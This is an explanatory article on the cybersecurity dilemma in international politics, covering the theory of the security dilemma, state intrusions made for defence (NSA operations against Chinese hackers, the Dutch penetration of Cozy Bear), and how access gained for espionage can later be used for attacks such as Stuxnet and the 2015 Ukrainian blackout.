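# The cybersecurity dilemma: why defensive intrusions look like preparation for attack

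## What the cybersecurity dilemma is

The cybersecurity dilemma is a problem in international politics that arises because states break into one another's computer networks partly to protect themselves, and the targets, which cannot tell the intruder's motive, treat the intrusion as a threat. The name comes from the 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* by Ben Buchanan, a political scientist then at Harvard. Buchanan adapted the much older idea of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure, though neither wants to attack.

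Suppose two states distrust each other but neither wants war. Technicians in one state find foreign code on a network that its armed forces use to move fuel and ammunition, and they trace it to the other state. A few weeks later, the other state's technicians make a similar discovery on one of their own military networks. Each government broke in to learn what its rival's hackers were planning and to block it, but neither knows that the other had the same purpose. Each can see that its rival has got into a system it would need on the first day of a war, has had time to study it, and might be able to shut it down. Because it would be dangerous to assume the best and be wrong, each government looks harder inside the other's networks, which means more intrusions for the other side to find.

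Buchanan thinks that two nations that don't want to harm each other, but don't trust each other either, "will often find it prudent to penetrate each other's systems". Defense One (2017) described how this could lead to a cycle of threats between the United States and Russia. Russian officials would see American implants (code left hidden in Russian systems) as an offensive operation, and Russia would respond with measures it considered defensive but that threatened the United States.

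### The security dilemma before computers

Scholars often find the idea in Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. The modern theory dates from around 1950, when two writers arrived at it separately.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield argued in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Only a historian, long afterwards, can see that each side was half right and that "a terrible predicament" lay behind the quarrel. Such a war can start without a criminal on either side, because ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough if the situation is bad enough.

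The other was the political scientist John Herz, who supplied the term and the mechanism. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition that international relations theorists call anarchy. Each group worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Their preparations alarm the first group, and the cycle repeats even if every group wants only safety.

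Herz and Butterfield explained the fear differently. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, read Herz as tracing it to the structure of a world where groups must "kill or perish", and Butterfield to a failure of imagination, in which leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot grasp that others might sincerely fear them. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming what he called "Hobbesian fear", but Herz disagreed, as Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008).

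Booth and Wheeler distinguish two dilemmas for officials who see a rival arming. The first is a dilemma of interpretation, whether the weapons are for defence or attack, and the second is a dilemma of response, whether to deter or reassure. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither side intended, while misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. Interpretation is hard partly because weapons are ambiguous. A defensive system can also support an attack, which is how Russian and Chinese planners have read American missile defences. It is also hard because officials cannot directly observe a rival's intentions, which governments deliberately conceal.

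### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

Peace would be hard to explain if Herz's vicious circle were always severe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines what makes it more or less severe, and most later work, including Buchanan's, builds on Jervis's answer.

Jervis noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have such a purely defensive option. The navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast, block any country's trade and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis called the British position half correct, because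 the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy could already seize Germany's colonies and trade.

Jervis argues that the severity of such fears depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. This affects arms races. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of a rival's new arms with fifty cents of its own. If the rival adds $100 million, the state answers with $50 million, the rival answers that with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking, so the total stays below $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, each answer is double the last and the race has no natural stopping point. The first variable also affects crises. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a government that hates the idea of war has a reason to start one before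 its rival does.

The other variable is whether an observer can tell attack and defence apart. This is sometimes easy, since a fixed fortress is no use for invading another country, and nor is a railway gauge that differs from the neighbour's, as Russia's did. But it is often hard. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis didn't go that far, but accepted that much depends on how a weapon is used. Egypt, for example, needed anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

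When offensive and defensive postures can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, and they get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons. Jervis therefore gave this variable more weight than whether defence has the advantage. A defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two postures nearly eliminates it. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

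| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: the dilemma is at its worst | The dilemma exists, but states may still find security policies that are compatible |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable |

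Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right. Fortifications favoured the defender, but the armies and mobile guns behind them could also attack. The only case for the bottom left is hypothetical, in which nuclear powers rely on missile submarines and someone becomes very good at hunting them. No case fits the top left perfectly, but Europe before 1914 came close. Leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, and felt pressure to mobilise first once war looked likely.

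Europe before 1914 is also Jervis's example for the bottom-right box. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and if the leaders had understood this technology, they could have dug in and waited. Those weapons put Europe in the best box, but its leaders based their decisions on beliefs that put it in the worst.

Rosato (2026) disputes that the dilemma comes and goes in this way, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face it and almost always compete as a result.

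### Buchanan's three steps

Buchanan's definition follows the pattern of the older security dilemma. A state that wants to keep its own networks secure will sometimes break into "strategically important networks" that belong to others. This threatens the other states' security, "often unintentionally", and so risks escalation and makes relations less stable. Rebecca Slayton, a science and technology studies scholar at Cornell University, quotes his wording in *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), by Nye, Kollars and colleagues, which collects reviews of Buchanan's book and his reply. The definition is narrower than the word "cybersecurity" might suggest, since it excludes criminals and intrusions into networks of no strategic importance. It does not require either state to be an aggressor.

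Buchanan places network intrusion in or near the top left box of Jervis's table, where attack seems to have the advantage and looks like defence. In the reply to reviewers, Buchanan denied thinking that attackers hold an advantage everywhere in cyberspace, but argued that for the balance of attack and defence "it is perception, not reality, which is most important". The senior officials who make the decisions widely believe that attackers have the upper hand.

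The first of the argument's three steps is that a state that wants the option of a serious, targeted cyber attack has to intrude early. In older kinds of conflict, states developed weapons at home and sent them abroad when they needed them, as Buchanan points out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a short summary that shares the book's main title. A cyber capability usually depends on the particular system it is meant to damage, so its makers need access to that system, and knowledge of it, long before any conflict. They also cannot easily use it against a different target. Even a government that wants the capability only as a deterrent, or as a plan it hopes never to use, has to intrude early. Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, described other states as intruding to "generate options and capabilities for themselves".

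One example is the American operation Nitro Zeus. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, recounts how American hackers in the early Obama years entered systems at Iran's Fordo nuclear facility and in Iran's financial, transport and air defence networks. They did so in case diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme failed, while the US government was also working to make that diplomacy succeed.

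A state also has a defensive reason to enter other people's networks. From inside a rival's systems, defenders can learn which targets the rival has picked and what tools it means to use, and can prepare for them. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describe the NSA doing this to Chinese hackers. Kello contrasts such intrusions with ordinary military intelligence. A satellite can count tanks from orbit, but defenders have to enter a rival's computers to assess the malicious code on them.

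Finally, any intrusion into an important network threatens the state that owns it, whatever the intruder intended, because access gained for spying can later serve an attack. Governments have always tended to judge armed rivals by their capabilities, since intentions are hard to read and can change, and they usually had a fair idea of what those capabilities were. Kello notes that in cyberspace, governments know their rivals have offensive tools, and some rivals have openly admitted it, but they don't know how powerful the tools are or where the rivals mean to use them. Officials who discover an intrusion may conclude that it is a contingency plan and nothing to worry about, or that an attack is close. Buchanan expects their conclusion to depend on how far they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general.

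Together, these steps explain why a discovered intrusion is poor evidence of intent. A state planning aggression would intrude, but so would a state that wants a deterrent or only wants warning of threats.

### Collecting and disrupting

Jervis worried about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, called the problem in Buchanan's account "related but distinct" because it involves telling an intruder who collects information from one who means to disrupt. The problem is older than computers, since a human spy can turn saboteur overnight, but Lindsay thought it especially acute in computer networks.

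The two distinctions are independent. A state can collect information for aggressive reasons, for instance by studying a neighbour's air defences before an invasion. It can also disrupt for defensive reasons, by disabling a server from which a rival is about to attack it. So even if a government could prove that its motives were defensive, it would not have proved that it was only collecting, or vice versa. For technicians and officials who have just found foreign code on a military network, the urgent question is usually Lindsay's, whether the intruder is there to collect information or to disrupt something.

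An intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a computer network, whatever its purpose. A defensive intrusion is one made to learn about or stop threats to the intruder's own security. The term describes the intruder's motive, and what the intruder does inside the network is most often espionage.

Cyber espionage means collecting data from a network without otherwise damaging it. For example, Russian hackers took large amounts of information from unclassified American government networks in the late 1990s, but the networks kept working. American investigators called the campaign Moonlight Maze.

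A cyber attack disrupts, corrupts or destroys data, systems or the machines they control, as when hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015. Everyday usage is looser, and news reports often call any breach an "attack", including data thefts that are plainly espionage.

Preparation for attack lies between the two. It means gaining access to a network and learning about it so that an attack can follow later. The American military calls this operational preparation of the environment. In Nitro Zeus, for example, the United States got into Iranian systems so that it could disrupt them if talks failed. Such preparation may do no damage for years, and during that time the intruder acts as a spy would, getting in, studying the system and avoiding notice.

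## Deciding to enter a foreign network for defence

An agency that protects a government's networks can do most of its work inside them. It can install firewalls, fix software flaws, look for malicious code it has seen before and clean up after breaches. But from there it can see only what reaches those networks. It can't see tools that a rival has written but not yet used, or the rival's list of upcoming targets. To find those, the agency has to look where the rival's hackers work, which can mean breaking into their computers.

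American officials faced this choice in the 2000s, when defence at home was going badly. The NSA called a long series of Chinese intrusions Byzantine Hades. According to the NSA's *Analysis of Chinese Methods and Performed Actions* (2015), a set of leaked slides, Defense Department systems had suffered at least 500 significant intrusions, and assessing the damage and rebuilding networks had cost more than $100 million. In 2007 hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American contractors. The NSA then set up a team to spot state hackers sooner, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018), and by 2013 the agency was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations.

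Lindsay doubted much of what Buchanan says about escalation but found the argument for defensive intrusions persuasive. Buchanan acknowledged to Defense One, however, that if firewalls could stop every intrusion, the Americans would not need to break into Chinese networks. The case for intruding therefore weakens as home defences improve.

As a middle course, an agency can read traffic as it crosses the internet without entering anyone's computer. Intelligence officers call this passive collection. Canada's signals intelligence agency had more than 200 sensors around the world for this purpose and used some of them to look for threats nobody had yet identified. Buchanan thinks the United States and its partners, which have the help of large telecommunications companies, probably need intrusions less than other countries do. But passive collection catches only what hackers send, and much of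 what a defender wants to know stays on the hackers' machines.

### Targets and tools

The best-documented defensive intrusion is the NSA's operation against a group of Chinese hackers it called Byzantine Candor, part of the larger Byzantine Hades campaign. Buchanan reconstructs it from a document that Snowden leaked. Staff at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, who defend American networks, asked Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, for "actionable intelligence" on the group. The unit first broke into machines that the hackers were routing their operations through, and watched the hackers from there. It then followed them back to five of the computers they worked from.

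Those computers held information on the group's future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials and of employees of the government and its defence contractors. Defenders who stay inside their own networks usually learn who a hacker is targeting when the first malicious email arrives, if they notice it at all. If they know the targets in advance, they can warn them and watch their accounts.

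The NSA also found the source code of the group's tools, some of them new. Much of the defence inside one's own network relies on comparing incoming code with code that has already done harm somewhere, so a new tool tends to get through until a victim finds it. A defender who has the tool early can set up automated systems to detect it. If the tool depends on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the defender can tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone. Michael Daniel, then the cybersecurity coordinator at the US National Security Council, said that cyber capabilities are "very easy to defend against" for anyone who knows much about them, which is why governments guard theirs so closely.

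The NSA fed intelligence of this kind into a system that, by 2011, was blocking 28 categories of threat. In one case the system stopped a Byzantine Hades attempt against four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because the defenders knew about it in advance. Buchanan does not trace that success to the five computers, and the warning may have come from passive collection. The case is good evidence that advance knowledge helps defenders, but weaker evidence that they needed an intrusion to get it.

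### Who did it, and what is coming

In January 2018, the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur revealed that the Dutch had entered the network of the Russian group known as Cozy Bear. They relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, as Euronews (2018) reported. Cozy Bear had been breaking into governments, energy firms and telecommunications companies since 2010.

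De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that in the summer of 2014 a team from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, got into the group's network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The team also gained access to a security camera covering the entrance to the room where about ten hackers usually worked. The AIVD collected pictures of everyone who came in, compared them with pictures of known Russian spies, and concluded that Russia's external intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that the Kremlin has denied any government involvement.

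An investigator at home would have had trouble reaching that conclusion. The traces that hackers leave on a victim's network can point to the wrong country if they worked through machines abroad or planted false clues. A photograph of a known intelligence officer walking into the room is much harder to dismiss.

The Dutch also used their access to warn the United States. In November 2014 they saw Cozy Bear preparing to break into the US State Department and told the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. The Russians still got into the unclassified part of the network. During the 24-hour struggle that followed, the Dutch told the Americans which servers the Russians were using to control their code inside the department. The Americans cut those servers off, and the Russians kept trying to reconnect until the defenders expelled them. By then the Russians had used their access to the department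 to trick a White House employee into giving up a password, which got them into White House email. In 2015 the Dutch watched the same group take thousands of emails and documents from the Democratic Party, but the United States took months to grasp what their warning meant. The Dutch intrusion made the defence faster and better informed but did not prevent any of the three breaches.

American experience with North Korea supports this. The NSA entered North Korean networks in 2010, according to The New York Times' *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015). After hackers destroyed computers at the film studio Sony Pictures in November 2014, this access helped persuade President Obama to blame North Korea publicly. James Lewis, a cyberwarfare expert at a Washington think tank, said the speed and certainty of the accusation suggested "some kind of inside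 view".

That inside view had not prevented the attack on Sony. The hackers sent their first deceptive emails to the company in early September, then spent about two months mapping its systems and planning the damage. Two American officials said that the NSA should have been able to see those emails, but they did not look unusual. One person briefed on the investigation said the intelligence agencies "couldn't really understand the severity" of what was coming. An agency inside a rival's network sees many preparations, most of which lead to ordinary spying, and it still has to guess which one will lead to a destructive attack.

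CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea for Sony attack* (2015) reported that private security companies doubted North Korea was responsible for the Sony attack, and that American officials responded by citing classified information the companies could not see. Evidence from an intrusion can convince the government that holds it, but that government can seldom show it to anyone else without revealing its source.

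An intrusion can also uncover a breach that the victim has missed. In 2015, Israeli government hackers inside the network of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, found hacking tools that could only have come from the NSA. Israel alerted the NSA, whose investigation found that the Russian government had the tools, according to The Washington Post's *Israel hacked Kaspersky, then tipped NSA about what it found*. Although the NSA is one of the best-equipped defenders in the world, it learned of its loss through an ally's intrusion. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article on the CIA's website, argues more generally that an agency that gives up cyber espionage becomes worse at detecting espionage against itself.

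Across these cases, intrusions were best at revealing a rival's targets and tools and at identifying who was behind a breach. Officials probably most want warning of a particular attack, but the public record contains the least evidence that intrusions provide it. That record is skewed, though, because a successful warning may leave nothing for newspapers to report.

### What leaked documents can prove about motive

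Byzantine Candor is strong evidence that states sometimes intrude for defence. The people who protect American networks asked for information that would help them do so. They made the request in secret documents, so they had little reason to invent a respectable motive.

But a document that records one motive does not rule out others. The NSA's *Combination of Offensive and Defensive Missions* (2015), an article from the agency's internal newsletter of April 2011, describes an operation against another Chinese group, Byzantine Raptor. The operation began as defence of American networks, when defenders passed on a tip after a Chinese intrusion into the Defense Department. The NSA's intruders used the tip to gain lasting access to a server the group worked through. The server also carried documents that the Chinese were stealing from the United Nations, and the NSA collected those too, without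 having to break into anything else. The agency calls this "fourth party collection", meaning the collection of what another country's spies have already taken.

A state that learns about a rival's tools can similarly use them itself. In the NSA's *Is there fifth party collection*, a leaked discussion among staff, one employee recalled another group of hackers who had found a zero-day and were using it with great success against a target the agency was also pursuing. The NSA picked up the zero-day through passive collection and used it too, which the employee called a "big win". A defender could instead have reported the flaw to the software's maker.

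The motives for an intrusion can also change while the access stays the same. In North Korea the NSA at first wanted intelligence on the nuclear programme and the leadership, along with signs of attacks on American forces in South Korea. After an attack in 2013 knocked out almost 50,000 computers and servers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, the North's hackers became "the big target", a former official told The New York Times. A leaked document from 2010 would have described the NSA's purpose accurately at the time but been out of date by 2013.

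There is less evidence in the Dutch case, and what is public comes from anonymous sources. De Volkskrant reports that American intelligence services were eager to leak because they wanted to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. The newspaper also calls it something of a fluke that the Dutch hackers acquired such useful information, so the later benefits to American defenders are little evidence of why the AIVD entered the network. Knowing who the intruders were would not have reassured anyone in Moscow, because they belonged to the AIVD's computer network attack team, which had permission to attack hostile networks as well as enter them. A separate team handled defence.

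Historians can weigh all this years later, but if the Chinese operators had found the NSA on their five computers, they would have had no internal memo to consult. Nothing on the machines would have shown whether the intrusion was defensive. Buchanan asked, in comments to Defense One, whether the operators would have recognised a defensive purpose or feared something worse.

### Slayton's objection

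Slayton argues in the 2018 roundtable that Buchanan's definition gets the motive wrong, because states intrude to protect their security in general and to gain economic, political and military advantages, not to assure their own cybersecurity. One example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, which was meant to protect Israel from an Iranian bomb and to serve as an alternative to an air strike. Another is Chinese industrial espionage, conducted for profit and sometimes for military gain. In the roundtable, Buchanan addressed Slayton's criticism about whether attackers have the advantage, but did not respond to this one.

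Much of the evidence supports Slayton. The NSA entered North Korean networks mainly for reasons unrelated to protecting computers, and it used the Byzantine Raptor server for general intelligence. Byzantine Candor is the clearest exception. It shows that cybersecurity is sometimes the reason for an intrusion, but not how often.

If "defensive" covers protection against warheads as well as hackers, it includes spying on North Korea's nuclear programme but still excludes stealing a company's designs to undercut its prices. Counting such theft too, on the grounds that a richer state is a safer one, would make every intrusion defensive and the word useless.

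On this reading, Buchanan's core argument still holds and applies to more cases, because the network's owner faces the same problem whatever the intruder was worried about. In the older security dilemma, the protection and the threat did not have to be of the same kind. Britain's navy protected its shipping and threatened Germany's colonies. Similarly, a state may enter a military network to monitor missiles, and the owner may fear for its ability to move fuel.

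Buchanan's most hopeful remedy, better firewalls, would be less effective. It would remove the need for intrusions meant to protect networks, but a government that wants to count a neighbour's warheads would keep intruding even if its own networks were perfectly secure.

The broad reading also includes cases where the target is right to be afraid. Stuxnet was defensive in this sense, since its makers wanted to stop a threat. But Iranian officials who discovered the code and assumed the worst would have been right, because it was there to break their machines. A security dilemma requires an intruder who would rather do no damage. With that condition, the argument holds for much espionage and for contingency plans such as Nitro Zeus, but not for sabotage already under way.

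Slayton adds a complication that might make intrusions calming. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that if attacking armies depend more on command and communications than defending armies do, cyber attacks hurt invaders most. If so, countries might be harder to conquer when networks are easy to break into. But this argument concerns the overall military balance, and would do little to reassure a government that has just found an intruder and doesn't know what the intruder wants.

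### What the decision costs

The agency that carries out an intrusion gets the benefits, so they are easy to count. Some of the harms fall on other people or appear years later.

An agency that enters a foreign network risks being discovered. In 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University. Their evidence, according to SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers*, included the timing of the activity, what the intruders typed, the mistakes they made and the tools they used. Once a target knows an intruder's tools and habits, it can look for them elsewhere, so an agency that uses the same tools for several purposes may lose all of those operations at once.

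An agency can also lose its source without anyone discovering the intrusion. The Dutch were inside Cozy Bear's network for between one and two and a half years, and de Volkskrant points out that a change as ordinary as a different firewall can end such access. Using the intelligence adds the risk of exposure. Each time the Americans cut off a server during the fight over the State Department's network, they gave the Russians reason to wonder how the Americans had found it so fast. A defender has to keep taking this risk, because intelligence protects a network only if someone acts on it.

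Allies add another risk, because an agency that enters a foreign network partly to help them should expect to lose some control over the secret. The Americans were grateful enough to send cake and flowers to the AIVD's headquarters, but American officials later told reporters about the remarkable access of a "western ally". The Dutch services were furious and became much more careful about what they shared.

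The target's fear is the hardest consequence to estimate. Buchanan compares a defensive intrusion with stationing troops on a rival's territory to watch for signs of an invasion. The troops might well improve the defence, but sending them would itself be an invasion. Governments tolerate spying much more readily than that, so an intrusion seems minor by comparison, but it seems more serious to the target when the network is important. China's Ministry of State Security has accused the NSA of entering the national centre that keeps Beijing Time, in an intrusion it traced back to March 2022. The Hacker News reported the ministry as saying that a cyber attack on such facilities could disrupt communications, finance, power and transport. A public accusation is also propaganda, so it is uncertain how frightened Chinese officials were, but it shows what they can plausibly say when they find a foreign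 intruder in a system on which so much else depends.

The fear also depends partly on what an intruder might do by accident. Snowden said that someone caused a 2012 internet outage in Syria by making a mistake while trying to spy. Buchanan told Defense One that it is hard to know whether the story is true, but that the possibility of such accidents makes any intrusion more threatening.

An agency can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which networks it enters. In the Byzantine Candor and Cozy Bear operations, the intruders entered the hackers' own computers and learned who the hackers were, what tools they used and whom they targeted. Those computers were valuable to their owners, but they did not run a power grid or supply an army. If the purpose is to defend networks, the rival's hackers are the natural place to look, and an agency that proposes to enter a power company or a fuel depot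 instead should have to explain what it expects to learn there.

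## How access gained for spying can be used for attack

An intruder who is copying files from a power company can often delete them too. Cutting off power to the company's customers at a chosen moment is much harder, and an intruder who has only been copying files may be months away from being able to do it. The time needed for repurposing, which means using access gained for espionage in an attack, therefore depends on the attack.

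### The work behind a precise attack

A country can build a missile at home and aim it at any target within range, but a serious cyber attack needs early access to its particular target (the first of Buchanan's three steps). Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) add in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that what the attack does, how long its effects last and how much unintended damage it causes also depend on how well the attackers know the network and can predict what its defenders will do.

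This knowledge matters most in industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps, turbines and electrical switches. Engineers build each system around a particular plant, so an attack that works on one may do nothing to another. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a guide for defenders of these systems, divides an attack into two stages. In the first, which it classes as espionage, the intruders get in, learn their way around, collect information and make sure they can return. In the second, they use that information to develop, test and carry out an attack on that plant.

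| Work | Does a spy do it too? | Where it mostly happens |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: getting into the network | Yes | In the target's network |
| Mapping: learning what is there and how it works | Yes, but often in less depth | In the target's network |
| Persistence: staying without being removed | Yes, sometimes for longer than an attacker | In the target's network |
| Tailoring and testing: fitting the attack to the target | No | On the attacker's own equipment |
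| Execution: causing the damage | No | In the target's network |

The last column complicates the comparison with missiles. Attackers usually do the tailoring and testing on their own systems, using equipment like the target's and stolen data. Assante and Lee expect only brazen attackers who think little of the defenders to experiment on the live system. So before the attack, the target can usually see only work that a spy would also do.

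Preparing an attack differs from spying in some ways, however. A spy who wants a power company's emails doesn't need to learn which switch feeds which town. Buchanan and Cunningham cite a 2015 Chinese book on cyber war, whose authors, from military research and teaching institutes, wrote that preparing an attack takes more detailed information and far more concealment than espionage. Intruders also differ in how long they need access. In a passage quoted in the SANS Institute's *What Will Your Attack Look Like*, Assante contrasts spies, who "want to stay in your system and siphon valuable data", with intruders who need to stay only until they reach their goal. Some of the latter plan from the start to reveal themselves.

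Spying on a control system can also do damage by accident. The equipment is sensitive, and Assante and Lee warn that even looking for the devices on such a network can interrupt communications that the plant needs. The target might then treat the fault as a deliberate attack, even if the intruding state only meant to spy.

In a secret 2012 directive, later leaked by Snowden, President Obama told American agencies to identify foreign targets and to "establish and maintain" the ability to attack them. According to the directive, this could take "considerable time and effort" where the agencies did not already have access and tools. Spies who are already inside a network have done part of that work, even if nobody was planning an attack when they broke in.

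### American and Chinese definitions

*Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*, a 2010 memorandum from General James Cartwright to American military commanders, defines cyber operational preparation of the environment, the military's term for preparing for attack, as "non-intelligence enabling functions" carried out in cyberspace "to plan and prepare for potential follow-on military operations". This includes identifying data, network configurations and connected physical structures to find weaknesses, and taking steps to secure access to a system, or control of it, "during anticipated hostilities".

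The word "non-intelligence" separates preparation from espionage by its purpose. A spy would also want to identify data and network configurations and be able to return. Before 2010 the American military often used the term "computer network exploitation" both for collecting intelligence and for preparing for another operation. Cartwright's new term replaced it for the second use. The change helped commanders work out whose authority an operation fell under, but a foreign technician looking at the activity would have seen no difference.

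The word "potential" means that preparation of the environment does not require a specific planned operation. It therefore covers work by a government that wants an option it hopes never to use, as the United States did with Nitro Zeus in Iran. Cartwright used a different term, advance force operations, for work that supports a specific planned operation, which can include placing weapons inside a network.

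Cartwright also noted that a cyber attack may take effect long after it is delivered. A network can work normally for months after attackers have planted the means to damage it. The target therefore has difficulty distinguishing preparation from attack, as well as from espionage.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's Academy of Military Science, makes a similar point more bluntly. It says cyber surveillance and cyber attack work on essentially identical principles. In Buchanan and Cunningham's translation, an operator can "just press a key or initiate a sequence of commands", and the conversion from one to the other "is immediately completed".

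Taken literally, this claim is wrong about most powerful attacks. According to the 2015 Chinese book, a cyber attack with significant effects depends on "ample preparations" made earlier and can't be decided on as the situation requires. Both texts can be right if the operator in the 2013 book has already done the preparation, and pressing the key is the last step of a long job. An intruder who has only read email may be able to delete it with a keystroke, but can't stop a turbine that way.

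The 2013 book says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the book never reconciles this with its claim that surveillance can become attack at once. It is evidence of how some Chinese strategists thought in 2013, and their views may have changed since.

### The spying that came before Stuxnet

Stuxnet required an unusual amount of knowledge about its target, because the code made the centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant misbehave in very specific ways. Buchanan and Cunningham estimate that the reconnaissance took months, if not years, and note that the resulting code would have been useless against centrifuges in North Korea.

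Some of the evidence for this reconnaissance comes from Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), which describes a very skilled group of hackers. One of the group's tools was Fanny, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) probably created in July 2008. Its main purpose was to map networks not connected to the internet. Fanny used two zero-days that the makers of Stuxnet added to their own code in June 2009 and March 2010. Kaspersky concluded that the two groups had worked together in some way, usually with Fanny's makers as the senior partner.

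Fanny, a tool for mapping isolated networks, used the same flaws as Stuxnet, a tool for breaking machines, and used them first. Buchanan and Cunningham also say that espionage against Iranian targets informed the design of Stuxnet. That is very likely true, because nobody could have written such specific code without detailed knowledge of the plant it attacked. But Kaspersky did not report that Fanny ever reached the plant, or that anything it collected went into Stuxnet. The knowledge might have come from another tool or from a human source.

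Stuxnet is also a doubtful example of repurposing. Its makers may have wanted to damage the centrifuges from the beginning, in which case the spying was the first stage of the attack. The Ukrainian case is a better example of how access gained for one purpose can be used for another.

### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the switches at their substations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study funded by the US Department of Energy, the attackers hit three regional companies that day. They opened switches at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent engineers out to work the substations by hand and restored power in six hours. More than two months later, they still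 could not operate the switches remotely.

Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) concluded in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that the attackers had access more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory dates the groundwork to as early as May 2014, about nineteen months before the blackout. The earlier date is less certain because it assumes that deceptive emails let the attackers in, which is probable but not definite.

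The attackers needed some of that time to learn three different control programs, one for each company's grid. They also wrote code to disable the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so the engineers had to go out in person. Lee and colleagues thought the attackers' greatest strength was this patient reconnaissance, more than their tools or technical skill.

The attackers turned off the power themselves through the companies' own controls, much as an employee would, rather than with a malicious program. They also used a program that wipes computers, but only to support the attack and slow the recovery. Their use of the companies' controls makes the case more worrying for anyone who finds a spy in a control system. If the system can be used to do the damage, an intruder who has access to it and understands it needs little else.

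Buchanan and Cunningham say there is "some evidence" that the operation began as espionage and only later turned into an attack. The history of the malicious program BlackEnergy, which investigators found at all three companies, is consistent with this. In 2014 ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, warned that intruders were using BlackEnergy inside control systems at a number of organisations, but at the time it had found no attempt to damage or disrupt anything (ICS-CERT 2014). A later update to ICS-CERT's *Ongoing Sophisticated Malware Campaign Compromising ICS* (2014) dated the campaign to at least 2011 and attributed it to Russian state hackers. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that a Russian espionage campaign had used the same program to steal data from government agencies and from defence and energy firms.

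The early emails also suggest that the intruders were searching widely for information. One that reached a power company in May 2014 was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. The intruders may have collected whatever they could across Ukraine, found that they had got into electricity companies, and only then thought of causing a blackout.

But the same facts fit a group that wanted a blackout from the start and used spying tools to cause it. We can't tell what the users of a program wanted at a particular company from how the program was used before. ICS-CERT (2016) could not confirm that BlackEnergy played any role in the attack, and thought that if it did, it was most likely used for reconnaissance and preparation.

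Had the Ukrainians discovered the intruders in the summer of 2015, they would have found people stealing passwords and exploring the network, but no damage. Even if the intruders were only spying at that point, their access was enough to support a blackout by December.

A second blackout followed in 2016. This time the attackers used code written for Ukrainian control systems. The code automated much of the work and would have let them attack on a larger scale. This was closer to Stuxnet, whose creators built their knowledge of the target into the weapon itself.

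### Crude damage and chosen effects

Most intrusions probably teach the intruder little about machinery, but they may still allow an attack on data. An intruder who has spent a year reading a ministry's documents may be able to wipe its files within hours. Buchanan and Cunningham give this as their clearest example of repurposing, because the intruder needs no new access and the target may get no warning.

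Kim Zetter's *Hackers Were in Ukraine Systems Months Before Deploying Wiper* describes an attack on Ukrainian organisations while Russian troops were gathering on the border. The intruders had been inside the systems for months before they destroyed any data. Investigators had not yet tied the attack to a particular group, and the delay alone does not prove that the intruders spent those months spying. The case does show that intruders can quietly hold access for a long time and then use it to destroy data.

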